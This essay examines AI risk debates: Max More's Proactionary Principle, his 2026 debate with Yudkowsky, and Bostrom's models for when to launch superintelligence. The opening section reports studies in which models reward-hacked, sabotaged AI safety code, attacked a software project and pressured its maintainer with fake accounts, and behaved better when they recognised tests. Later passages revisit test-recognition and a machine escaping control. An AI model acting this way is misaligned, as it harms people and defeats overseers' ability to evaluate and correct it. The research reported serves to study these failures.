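Some of the results look much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave an Anthropic model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training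 that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as before, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's claim that training has effects its designers did not choose, but it also suggests that designers can reduce some of these effects.

A more troubling case occurred in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. The institute's staff then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack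 would be harmful.

This is close to what Yudkowsky told Hibbard in their argument about smiling faces, that a machine can know what people value without being guided by it. It weakens a common reply to his early work, that language models clearly understand human values and so have solved the hard part. However, the institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and given it internet access, so the test does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. A model that attacks a software project during a hacking test is also very different from one whose goal is to get rid of humanity.

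Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which suggests that developers can train such behaviour away, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against deception, and its rate of covert misconduct fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the training also made o3 better at recognising tests, and it behaved better when it thought it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes nobody is checking, a situation Yudkowsky has worried about since his argument with Hibbard.

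## Max More's rule for judging new technology, applied to AI

Yudkowsky now wants anyone who builds a superintelligent machine to have to prove it safe, while Max More, another veteran of the Extropians' email list, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop them. More proposed this in 2004 as part of the Proactionary Principle, a set of rules for judging new technologies that he wrote in opposition to the precautionary principle. He has since applied the rules to AI, and in January 2026 he and Yudkowsky argued about it in public.

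### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle allows governments to act against a possible danger before scientists have established that it is real. It began in early nineteenth-century Germany as a call to conserve forests so that each generation would have as much wood as the one before, according to *The Proactionary Principle*, a Breakthrough Institute article that discusses More's idea.

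The wording of the precautionary principle varies widely. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full certainty was no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The Wingspread Declaration, from later in the 1990s, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

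In *The Proactionary Principle*, More quotes both wordings of the precautionary principle and finds six faults in it. He argues that its users imagine the worst about a new technology while assuming that doing without it is harmless. They neglect natural dangers such as infection and hunger, overlook the harm that regulation does, and leave out the benefits of technology. They make innovators look reckless and so force them to prove their innocence. They also bypass the common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. If people had always followed the principle, he writes, they would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

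These complaints fit the Wingspread wording much better than the Rio wording. The Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, so officials who follow it already have to consider what a restriction costs. Max More notices this difference but still concludes that every version is inadequate, without showing what is wrong with the Rio version. The Rio version matters most for superintelligence because it covers threats of irreversible damage, and extinction is irreversible.

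### More's ten rules

More wrote the principle after a meeting that the Extropy Institute held in 2004, at which Kurzweil was one of the keynote participants. His first draft had seven rules. In the revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he announced nine and then listed ten:

1. Freedom to innovate: people who propose a restriction bear the burden of proof.
2. Objectivity: decide by an explicit process based on science, using disinterested experts and someone appointed to argue the other side.
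3. Comprehensiveness: consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and estimate the opportunities lost by giving up a technology.
4. Openness: consider the interests of everyone the decision could affect, and let them contribute.
5. Simplicity: use methods no more complex than necessary.
6. Triage: deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
7. Symmetrical treatment: judge natural and technological risks by the same standard.
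8. Proportionality: restrict an activity only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, make allowance for harm that people could adapt to, and keep the restriction in proportion.
9. Prioritisation: put people and other intelligent life before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.
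10. Renewal: arrange in advance for something to trigger a review of the decision.

More counts the harm from restricting a technology the same way as harm from the technology itself. A restriction can do harm directly, as when a ban on pesticides leads to more disease than the pesticides would have caused. It can also do harm indirectly by slowing growth, which leaves people poorer and therefore less healthy. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who reduced More's ten rules to five in The Technium, adds that the harm from inaction may become visible only over time.

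When neither side can show whether a new machine is safe, the burden of proof decides whether its makers may switch it on. They may under More's wording, but not under the Wingspread wording. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, point out that people's views on how much proof is enough tend to follow their interests. A company that pollutes a water supply profits from acting soon and doesn't bear all the harm, while the people who drink the water would rather wait. An AI company is in a similar position, since it would collect most of the profit from a superintelligence and everyone would share the risk. More's openness rule gives other people a hearing but no power to stop the project.

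### A licence for large training runs

Suppose a government wants to require a licence for any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and to grant it only after the developer passes safety tests. Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated nine times that many operations, so the rule would affect the largest companies.

Under More's rules, the government would have to justify the licence, compare it with milder measures such as liability, and count what people lose while developers wait for approval. It would also have to plan a review, which is sensible anyway because better algorithms would soon let developers train equally capable models below the limit.

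At 150,000 deaths a day, a 60-day wait for a licence would lead to at most 9 million deaths, and only if the new model would have ended all death on its first day. That is 0.11 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive, so the licence would save more lives than the wait lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.11 percentage points. A two-year wait would lead to up to 110 million deaths, so the licence would have to lower the chance by about 1.3 points. The true death toll from waiting would be far smaller, because no model will end all death in a day.

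The benefit is much harder to estimate. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and the safety tests remove a tenth of that, the licence lowers the risk by one percentage point. This justifies the 60-day wait but not the two-year one, even with the most generous assumption about cures. If the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, the same tests lower it by only 0.01 percentage points, so even 60 days is too long.

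More's rules do not determine which estimate to use, so two officials could follow all ten honestly and still disagree about the licence. He says that a harm must have "significant probability" but gives no threshold. The triage rule favours work on ageing, which certainly kills people, over precautions against an extinction that may never happen. Under the prioritisation rule, officials should give priority to more certain threats and also to irreversible ones, which conflict for superintelligence because extinction would be irreversible but is uncertain. More (2006) wants decision makers to rely on science instead of popular fears, but scientists have no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a risk.

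### Why More doubts a sudden leap

More expects machines to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky does, and he explained why in two essays in his newsletter in 2025. *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, published in June, argues that economies and organisations take a long time to absorb new technology. Factories changed gradually after electricity arrived, and software for sharing customers' details is of little use if salespeople don't trust each other with their leads. Differing national regulations and people's resistance to change also slow adoption. More therefore expects a surge of progress rather than an explosion. He also doubts that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence, because a machine that thinks faster does not necessarily understand intelligence any better.

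In *The Non-Singular Singularity*, published that August, More separates several ideas that people combine in the word "Singularity", including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a prediction horizon (a point beyond which nobody can forecast). He asks whether people could keep the accelerating change and avoid the other two. The horizon can move further away as people advance towards it, as More and Kurzweil had already discussed in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, so it need not be a single date.

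A reader of the August essay doubted that change was accelerating. American productivity grew by 110 per cent (about 2.1 per cent a year) between 1950 and 1985, but by only 79 per cent (about 1.7 per cent a year) over the next 35 years. Someone, apparently More, agreed in reply that the trend gives little support to a smooth acceleration, but noted that many believers in the Singularity expect a break in the trend, which past productivity figures cannot rule out.

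Most of More's brakes slow the use of AI in the wider economy. They have less effect on research inside an AI company, which can use a new model to help develop the next one without waiting for customers or regulators. The need for chips and time for experiments still limits this research.

The brakes also weaken More's argument that delay would lead to deaths. If hospitals and regulators would take years to adopt a superintelligence's cures, a short delay in building it would lead to fewer deaths than if they adopted the cures at once. A machine that had escaped control would not need a hospital's approval to act, so the brakes slow the benefits of superintelligence more than the disaster Yudkowsky fears. More also doubts that present kinds of AI will solve ageing soon, the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More*.

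### Which regulation he accepts

More's fullest treatment of the danger is his 2023 essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. That June, in *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood, who also expects great benefits from superintelligence, accused More of "binary thinking", as if people could only stop AI or hurry towards its benefits (Wood, 2023). Wood compared the situation to a journey towards a fertile valley on the far side of a dangerous river, where travellers can look for a place to build a bridge instead of turning back or wading in.

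More replied in a comment that he had never proposed hurrying without safety measures. His essay ends with a list of measures that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing. He would hold the makers and users of AI responsible through liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance. He pointed out that someone who wanted speed at any price would exempt AI companies from liability. He said his approach was to avoid "dangerous and damaging regulation".

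The disagreement is over which regulation does damage. More mainly opposes a central "Department of AI". He told Wood that such agencies nearly always end up forbidding trial and error, and gave the American nuclear regulator as his example. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the agency that is supposed to restrain it. He was less hostile to regulatory agencies in 2006, when he wrote that, "if involved", they should follow his principle.

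Excessive caution and regulatory capture are different failures. An over-cautious agency would delay every AI company, while a captured one might approve whatever the largest companies wanted and use licences to keep out their rivals. More is right that a government should plan for both, but capture is no reason to expect an agency to be too strict with the companies that captured it.

Nobody could sue after an extinction, so the liability and insurance that More favours could help only if developers had to buy cover beforehand. If a machine had a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and a court valued each life at only $1 million, the expected damages would be $820 billion. No insurer could pay the full claim. A government that applied More's measure and required cover for extinction would in practice ban the machine, unless its developer could show that the risk was much lower.

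Wood also objected to how More's essay estimated risk. More had quoted a method from the writer Rohit Krishnan, who lists eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the machine is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. Krishnan multiplies their probabilities. If each is 50 per cent, the result is about 0.4 per cent, and even if each is 90 per cent, it is only 43 per cent. But the conditions are not independent, because a machine that can improve itself is more likely to be uncontrollable. Some of them also may not be necessary, since a machine could cause a catastrophe without deceiving anybody.

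Wood argued that there are many routes to catastrophe, including hacking, design faults and unexpected interactions between AI systems, so their probabilities should add up. With four independent routes at 5 per cent each, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 18.5 per cent. More conceded that he had been uneasy about multiplying probabilities, and said he had later presented his list as a set of obstacles to disaster. He accepted Wood's method for the full range of AI risks but thought his list still suited the scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone. That is reasonable if the scenario can happen in only one way, which Wood disputes.

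### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More and Yudkowsky met online with Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who has long worked on existential risk, and Natasha Vita-More. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to an unscripted conversation among four old friends. The organisers disagreed with Yudkowsky, and their page, Human+ AI Project, describes his position as extreme and says his metaphors "collapse possibility into inevitability".

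There is also reason for some caution about the written accounts of the debate. Prisco, who wrote Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), places himself "firmly and unapologetically in the hardline pro-AI camp". Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is longer, but it is unsigned and reads as if a machine wrote it, so its wording may be unreliable. The two accounts agree on the main arguments.

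More argued that anyone who counts the risk of building AI must also count the risk of not building it, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and a superintelligence might save them. He described ageing as the extinction of every living person. The comparison has some force for people who care only about those now alive, but people who die of old age can leave children and a civilisation behind. More also argued that only a worldwide authoritarian government could stop AI development, and that such a government would threaten humanity's future.

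Yudkowsky repeated that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. More asked why many AIs with different training should all turn against people, and why they would not settle for good-enough outcomes or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky answered that Bill Gates wants many things but will not give you a billion dollars, and that a machine with a thousand goals is likewise no safer than a machine with one if none of the goals includes human welfare.

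This answers the suggestion that complicated goals are safe in themselves, but it does not show whether all the machines would lack concern for people. Their makers use similar methods and data, so the machines could easily share a fault. But if even a few machines cared about people, they might help restrain the others. Neither man had evidence that could settle the question.

According to Stellar Moments, More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, partly because good training data was running short. When he asked whether the danger was specific to such models, Yudkowsky said that any system whose makers cannot inspect its workings would cause much the same problems.

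Sandberg took a position between the two. He accepted that nobody can prove a complicated AI system perfectly safe, but thought that several imperfect safeguards might be enough. This is the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If four safeguards each miss one danger in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one danger in 10,000 gets past all four.

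This arithmetic is weak because it assumes that failures are unrelated. An intelligent machine, unlike a careless worker, might look for a way past every safeguard. A model that can tell when people are testing it could get past several safeguards with the same trick, and the chance of failure would then be much closer to one in ten. Stellar Moments reports that Sandberg conceded the safeguards would eventually fail and wanted to know whether people could build enough of them. Yudkowsky demanded near-certainty because he thought a single failure would leave no chance to try again.

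Sandberg also distinguished nuclear weapons, which need control from above, from computer viruses, which companies and volunteers handle well enough. He placed AI between the two. When Vita-More asked how a treaty would deal with a country that cheated, Yudkowsky imagined North Korea building AI and the United States and China bombing its data centres with conventional weapons. Sandberg did not find this far-fetched, because he thought dull treaty documents influence governments more than most people suppose. He thought the harder problem would be finding the data centres as AI came to need less hardware.

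Vita-More proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the preferences that machines express instead of only controlling them. Mindplex compares this to trade, in which both sides make concessions. It may be the right way to treat a machine that has its own interests, but it would protect people only if the machine valued fairness or gained more by trading with them than by taking what they have.

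The speakers came closest to agreement on uploading. Sandberg favours running copies of human brains as software, and Yudkowsky had some hope that a hundred very cautious uploaded people could slowly improve one another and check the results. Yudkowsky said the four speakers disagreed in their predictions, not their values. The licence example supports this claim, because the answer there depended mostly on the estimated chance of extinction.

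### When one error could be final

More wants people to learn "by acting", and others have applied the same idea to AI. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (2023), Ronald Bailey, a journalist who took part in the 2004 meeting, rejected the open letter of March 2023, arguing that people advance through trial and error and will do so with AI as well. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) likewise objects that precautionary rules treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent", and so prevent the experiments people would learn from.

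People can learn from trial and error only if they survive their errors. The encyclopedia article *Proactionary principle* gives the example of a company that wants to release a new life form into the wild. Testing it adequately would require simulating the whole biosphere, which the company may reasonably call impractical. The release could do irreparable harm, but under More's first rule, the people who want to prevent the release have to prove their case.

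Wood distinguishes between "harm", which is local and teaches people something, and "ruin", which is global. He would allow experiments that risk harm and apply much stricter rules to those that risk ruin. Some of More's rules support this. More discounts harms to which people could adapt, but nobody can adapt to extinction, so that risk would count in full. He also gives priority to irreversible effects. His rules on triage and the burden of proof are harder to reconcile with Wood's approach, because a warning about extinction remains hypothetical until it comes true.

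More could answer that people will learn from smaller errors first. They have already learned something from Claude's attack on a software project in July 2026, which did no lasting harm. How well this works depends on how fast the lessons reduce the danger. If developers run twenty trials and each has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, the overall chance is about 33 per cent. If the first trial carries the same 2 per cent chance but the lessons from each trial halve the danger of the next, the overall chance stays below 4 per cent, however many trials there are. Yudkowsky expects the lessons to fail with the first machine that can overpower its makers, so that the danger would jump at that point.

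One compromise would keep More's burden of proof for most AI and reverse it for machines that might be able to overpower everyone. The largest training runs would need prior approval, but medical software and ordinary language models would not. More's objection to a central agency applies here, since officials would have to decide which machines are dangerous enough and might keep widening the category. A legislature could limit this by writing the threshold into law and making it expire unless renewed, as More's tenth rule suggests.

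His fear of authoritarian government is a more serious objection, but its strength depends on what people need to build the dangerous technology. A comment on the essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom, often accused of calling for universal surveillance, considered it necessary for a particular case, a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. Training a leading AI model still takes a large data center, which inspectors can find without watching everybody. If better algorithms eventually let people build a superintelligence on a few home computers, a government could enforce the rule only by searching homes.

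## Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

Under More's rules, officials would count the deaths that a delay would cause, but the rules include no method for weighing those deaths against a risk of extinction. Nick Bostrom weighed them in 2003 by counting everyone who might ever live, and concluded that almost any delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. In 2026 he counted only people alive now, and found that they would often be best off if superintelligence were launched immediately or after a few years, even at a large risk of extinction.

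### Counting everyone who could ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. He cites an estimate that computers built around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and he puts the processing power of a human brain at 10^17 operations a second. Multiplying the number of stars by the computing power per star and dividing by the power of one brain gives enough capacity to simulate 10^38 people. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses about 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. If only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

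Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter who has it, should put safety ahead of rapid technological progress. He sums up this duty as "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1 per cent of it, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. He therefore values a one-point cut in the risk at more than ten million years of delay.

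This depends on counting possible people as much as actual ones. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now. Bostrom wrote in the same essay that someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and should care more about speed. He did not try to work out the balance.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made many academics take the dangers of AI seriously, called the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal and secular point of view. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes his latest paper as "a striking evolution in his thinking". The change may have been smaller, since he had already said in the 2003 essay that the answer depends on whom you count.

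### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to comparing the building of superintelligence to Russian roulette. A roulette player who puts down the gun is safe, but about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die if nobody cures ageing. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it, and it may be worth waiting a while for a better surgeon. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, he writes that one "could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

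Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculation, saving them for later work. More's description of ageing as the extinction of every living person also leaves them out.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is the global life expectancy of about 73 minus a median age of just over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. Someone who faced that rate forever would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

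(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

An immediate launch would therefore increase the life expectancy of the average person alive today unless the risk of extinction were above about 97 per cent. If superintelligence failed to stop ageing and raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

### How long to wait

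People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model looks for the best date, using these quantities:

- t is the number of years from now until the launch.
- m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5 per cent.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p0 is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which research lowers that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10 per cent a year makes r about 0.105.
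- E(t) is the number of further years that the average person alive today can expect to live.

The expected years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

The part before the plus sign is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The rest multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best launch time:

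t* = (1/r) · ln(p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1))

If the quantity inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best time is now.

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year. Then p0(m0 + r) is about 0.0652 and m0 − m1 is about 0.0243. Their ratio is 2.68, its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. The average person would expect 700 more years of life with a launch today and about 910 with a launch at the best time.

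The formula amounts to launching once the risk falls to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), whatever it was at the start. Until then, another year of research saves more people from a failed launch than die of other causes during the year. The table applies this rule to different speeds of progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is 50% now | Wait if it is 95% now |
|---|---|---|---|
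| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom prints 14.3 years where this table has 31, which looks like a slip, because his formula gives 31.)

In Bostrom's calculation, the best wait before launch is short when research is fast, because the work is soon finished. It can also be short when research is very slow, because most people alive now would die before the risk fell much. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, his rule is to launch at a 69 per cent risk. Anyone who cares about what happens after their own death would see such slow progress as a reason to wait longer.

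The model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is 0.76 per cent of a population of 8.2 billion. Bostrom's rate of 2.5 per cent is more than three times as high because he treats death as equally likely at every age, when most people with decades left to live will not die soon. Using 0.76 per cent in the worked example lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20 and lowers the risk at launch to about 6 per cent. The right answer would be somewhat under 20 years, since people would grow older and likelier to die while they waited, but still well above 9.4.

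### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing

Bostrom then adds other things that people care about, one at a time. The next table shows their cumulative effect on the same example, a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the limits for an immediate launch follow from his formulas.

| What the model includes | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait | Risk at launch |
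|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| A 3% yearly discount on the future | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Aversion to risk | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further away it is. At 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years people could expect to live after a successful launch are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 they could expect without superintelligence are worth about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people would risk, instead of 35 times as much, so the highest risk of death they should accept falls from 97 per cent to less than half that.

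If superintelligence also makes life better, waiting delays that improvement, so the best launch date is earlier. Bostrom points out that this effect is limited, because the more people value the new era, the more they want to be sure of reaching it. In this example, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch unless the risk were below about 34 per cent. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also starts to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike waiting for it.

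Bostrom includes risk aversion in his calculation because people may value a tenth century of life less than their next decade. He notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He uses a moderate degree of risk aversion taken from health economics research. Ignoring discounting, a person with that degree of aversion would refuse the coin flip for double the years but accept it for 2.6 times as many. Someone with 40 years left would accept an even chance of immediate death for an even chance of living another 104 years. That still seems rash, so a more typical person might want to wait longer before launch than his figures suggest.

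The best date also varies from person to person. In the version that counts only years of life, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch in about four months, at a 48 per cent risk. Someone who expects sixty should want to wait nearly thirteen years, until the risk is 13 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of public policy do, favours an earlier date, because the old and the sick cannot wait long and the poor have less to lose.

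Bostrom considers the reply that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, which would give the interests of the young more weight and favor a later launch. He thinks people believe this only because old age today brings illness and loneliness. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them. The argument about the poor also assumes that they would get the new medicine as soon as the rich, and Bostrom leaves most questions about who benefits out of the paper.

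### Why move fast and then pause

The models so far assume that safety research advances at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it will go much faster for a while once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to study the real system and use it in their research. He therefore separates the time before anyone has AGI from a deliberate pause between having it and deploying it widely.

In the scenarios of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25 per cent for the next year, which together cut it by almost half. It then falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. If AGI were available today with a 50 per cent risk, and the slower rate of 5 per cent applied after the first 1.3 years, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would be about 26 per cent.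 The best pause would be less than four months if the starting risk were 5 per cent, and more than six years if it were 80 per cent.

If a pause with the finished system is so productive, reaching that point sooner can make sense. Suppose AGI is five years away and research lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. With a 50 per cent risk today, the best plan in the model is to skip the five years if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a 26 per cent risk. Keeping to the original schedule would mean launching after 6.3 years at a risk of about 20 per cent. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to sum up the advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

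The reasons for speed are weaker than they look. In the model, about 12 per cent of people die during those five years, while the extra research reduces the risk by only six percentage points. At the real death rate, fewer than 4 per cent would die, and the slower schedule would be better if only years of life counted. The case for hurrying would then depend on impatience for a better life. The short pause also depends on the assumption that the most productive period of research lasts 1.3 years. Nobody has measured these rates, and if that period lasted five years, the best pause would be longer. Even so, a month of research on the dangerous machine itself is probably worth more than a month spent guessing what it will be like. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed a shorter wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, between generations of models.

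Bostrom's last model adds safety tests. The developers do not know how dangerous their system is, and consider seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. At the first test, their average estimate of the risk is 40 per cent. A pass lowers it to about 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. The best plan is then a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results, instead of a fixed date. Bostrom stresses that tests are useless if the people in charge ignore them. He also assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. A system that recognises tests and behaves well in them, as some already do to a degree, could pass every time even if it were very dangerous.

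### Ways a pause could backfire

In these models, a person can set the launch date. Bostrom admits that nobody can do so in reality, and he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm beyond delaying the benefits.

Some pauses would fail to stop the danger. Development could continue in secret or move to less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security could shift it to the armed forces, with less openness and perhaps worse safety research. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or fight over accusations of cheating. Badly designed rules could burden researchers with paperwork that doesn't reduce risk. And if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it could bring a sudden jump in AI ability before people had adapted to weaker systems.

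A pause that did stop development could also do damage. People would be exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI and to other threats that better AI might reduce. The economy could fall into recession, and people who had lost hope of growth might fight over existing resources. Enforcing the pause could make the world more totalitarian. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. Bostrom suggests this might happen if each new group of people in charge is healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so puts off the launch again.

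Campaigning for a pause might do harm even if no pause followed. People would stop listening to warnings if a pause came too early, or if governments ignored the campaigners and no disaster followed. The campaign might also alert governments to the military value of AI and speed up the race. AI companies might unite against their critics and sideline their own safety researchers, and a few activists might turn to violence.

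Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these dangers, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. An equally long list could be written of what might go wrong without a pause. He does mention that a failed campaign might still bring in money for safety research. Some of the dangers also make others less likely, since a regime strict enough to threaten freedom everywhere would leave few places for outlaws to work. On LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, one reader answered that a pause might have been too early in 2023 but was unlikely to be too early in 2026.

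Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, which differ in who imposes them. He most favours one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A moratorium imposed by one government could last longer, but it carries more of the dangers he lists, especially if it grows out of a popular movement against AI. An international prohibition with good inspection would reduce the danger of a military programme, but it is the most likely to become permanent, because the work could not continue in any country. He also considers letting developers launch once they meet safety standards. He thinks this might be better than a ban in theory but finds it hard to say what the standards should be, which was Yudkowsky's complaint in 2001.

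Bostrom's preferred kind of pause is probably too short for many of his own scenarios. These call for more than a year, but he says that any developer's lead is a few months. To pause for longer, the leader would have to persuade its rivals to stop too. Bostrom allows for this and imagines the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres are idle. This would need much of the same inspection as a ban, but for a shorter period.

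Bostrom says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It could still inform decisions about other measures, such as export controls on chips or taxes on data centres, which affect the pace of AI, intentionally or not.

### People who do not exist yet

Many readers on LessWrong thought Bostrom had chosen the wrong people to count. One compared his approach to advising somebody who wants to avoid death and doesn't care how many others he kills. The reader argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct.

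Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a sensible outlook, like a party in a parliament, but that he does not endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies before combining them. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in future millennia, so his assumption is closer to ordinary politics than *Astronomical Waste* was. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy.

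The critic's distinction greatly affects the result. Another reader proposed a test in which people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of future generations. In the worked example, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. They would still expect to live for about 820 years. Near the best date, waiting longer makes the launch much safer at little loss to people alive now, so even slight concern for future generations is enough to move the date by a decade.

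If the only aim were for humanity to survive, the best launch date would be much later still. Suppose that dangers other than AI have a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and that the risk from AI again starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The best wait is then about 38 years, and the risk at launch is below 1 per cent. That wait is four times as long as the best wait for people alive now, and the accepted risk is about a twentieth as large. It is still far shorter than ten million years, because other risks add up during the wait.

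Another objection accepts the person-affecting view. People alive now want more than long and pleasant lives, and many of them want humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. He argues that love for grandchildren favours a later launch, love for grandparents favours an earlier one, and the two roughly cancel out. The wish for humanity to continue is not offset in this way, since hardly anyone hopes for extinction. Bostrom said this wish belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had put off and might never write.

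One of his defenders doubted that the wish is strong, pointing out that people are having fewer children and that politics is nearly all about the living. That may be so, but even a weak wish can add years to the wait.

### Risk without consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom recommends haste while leaving himself able to deny it by saying he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones to a future that may never come.

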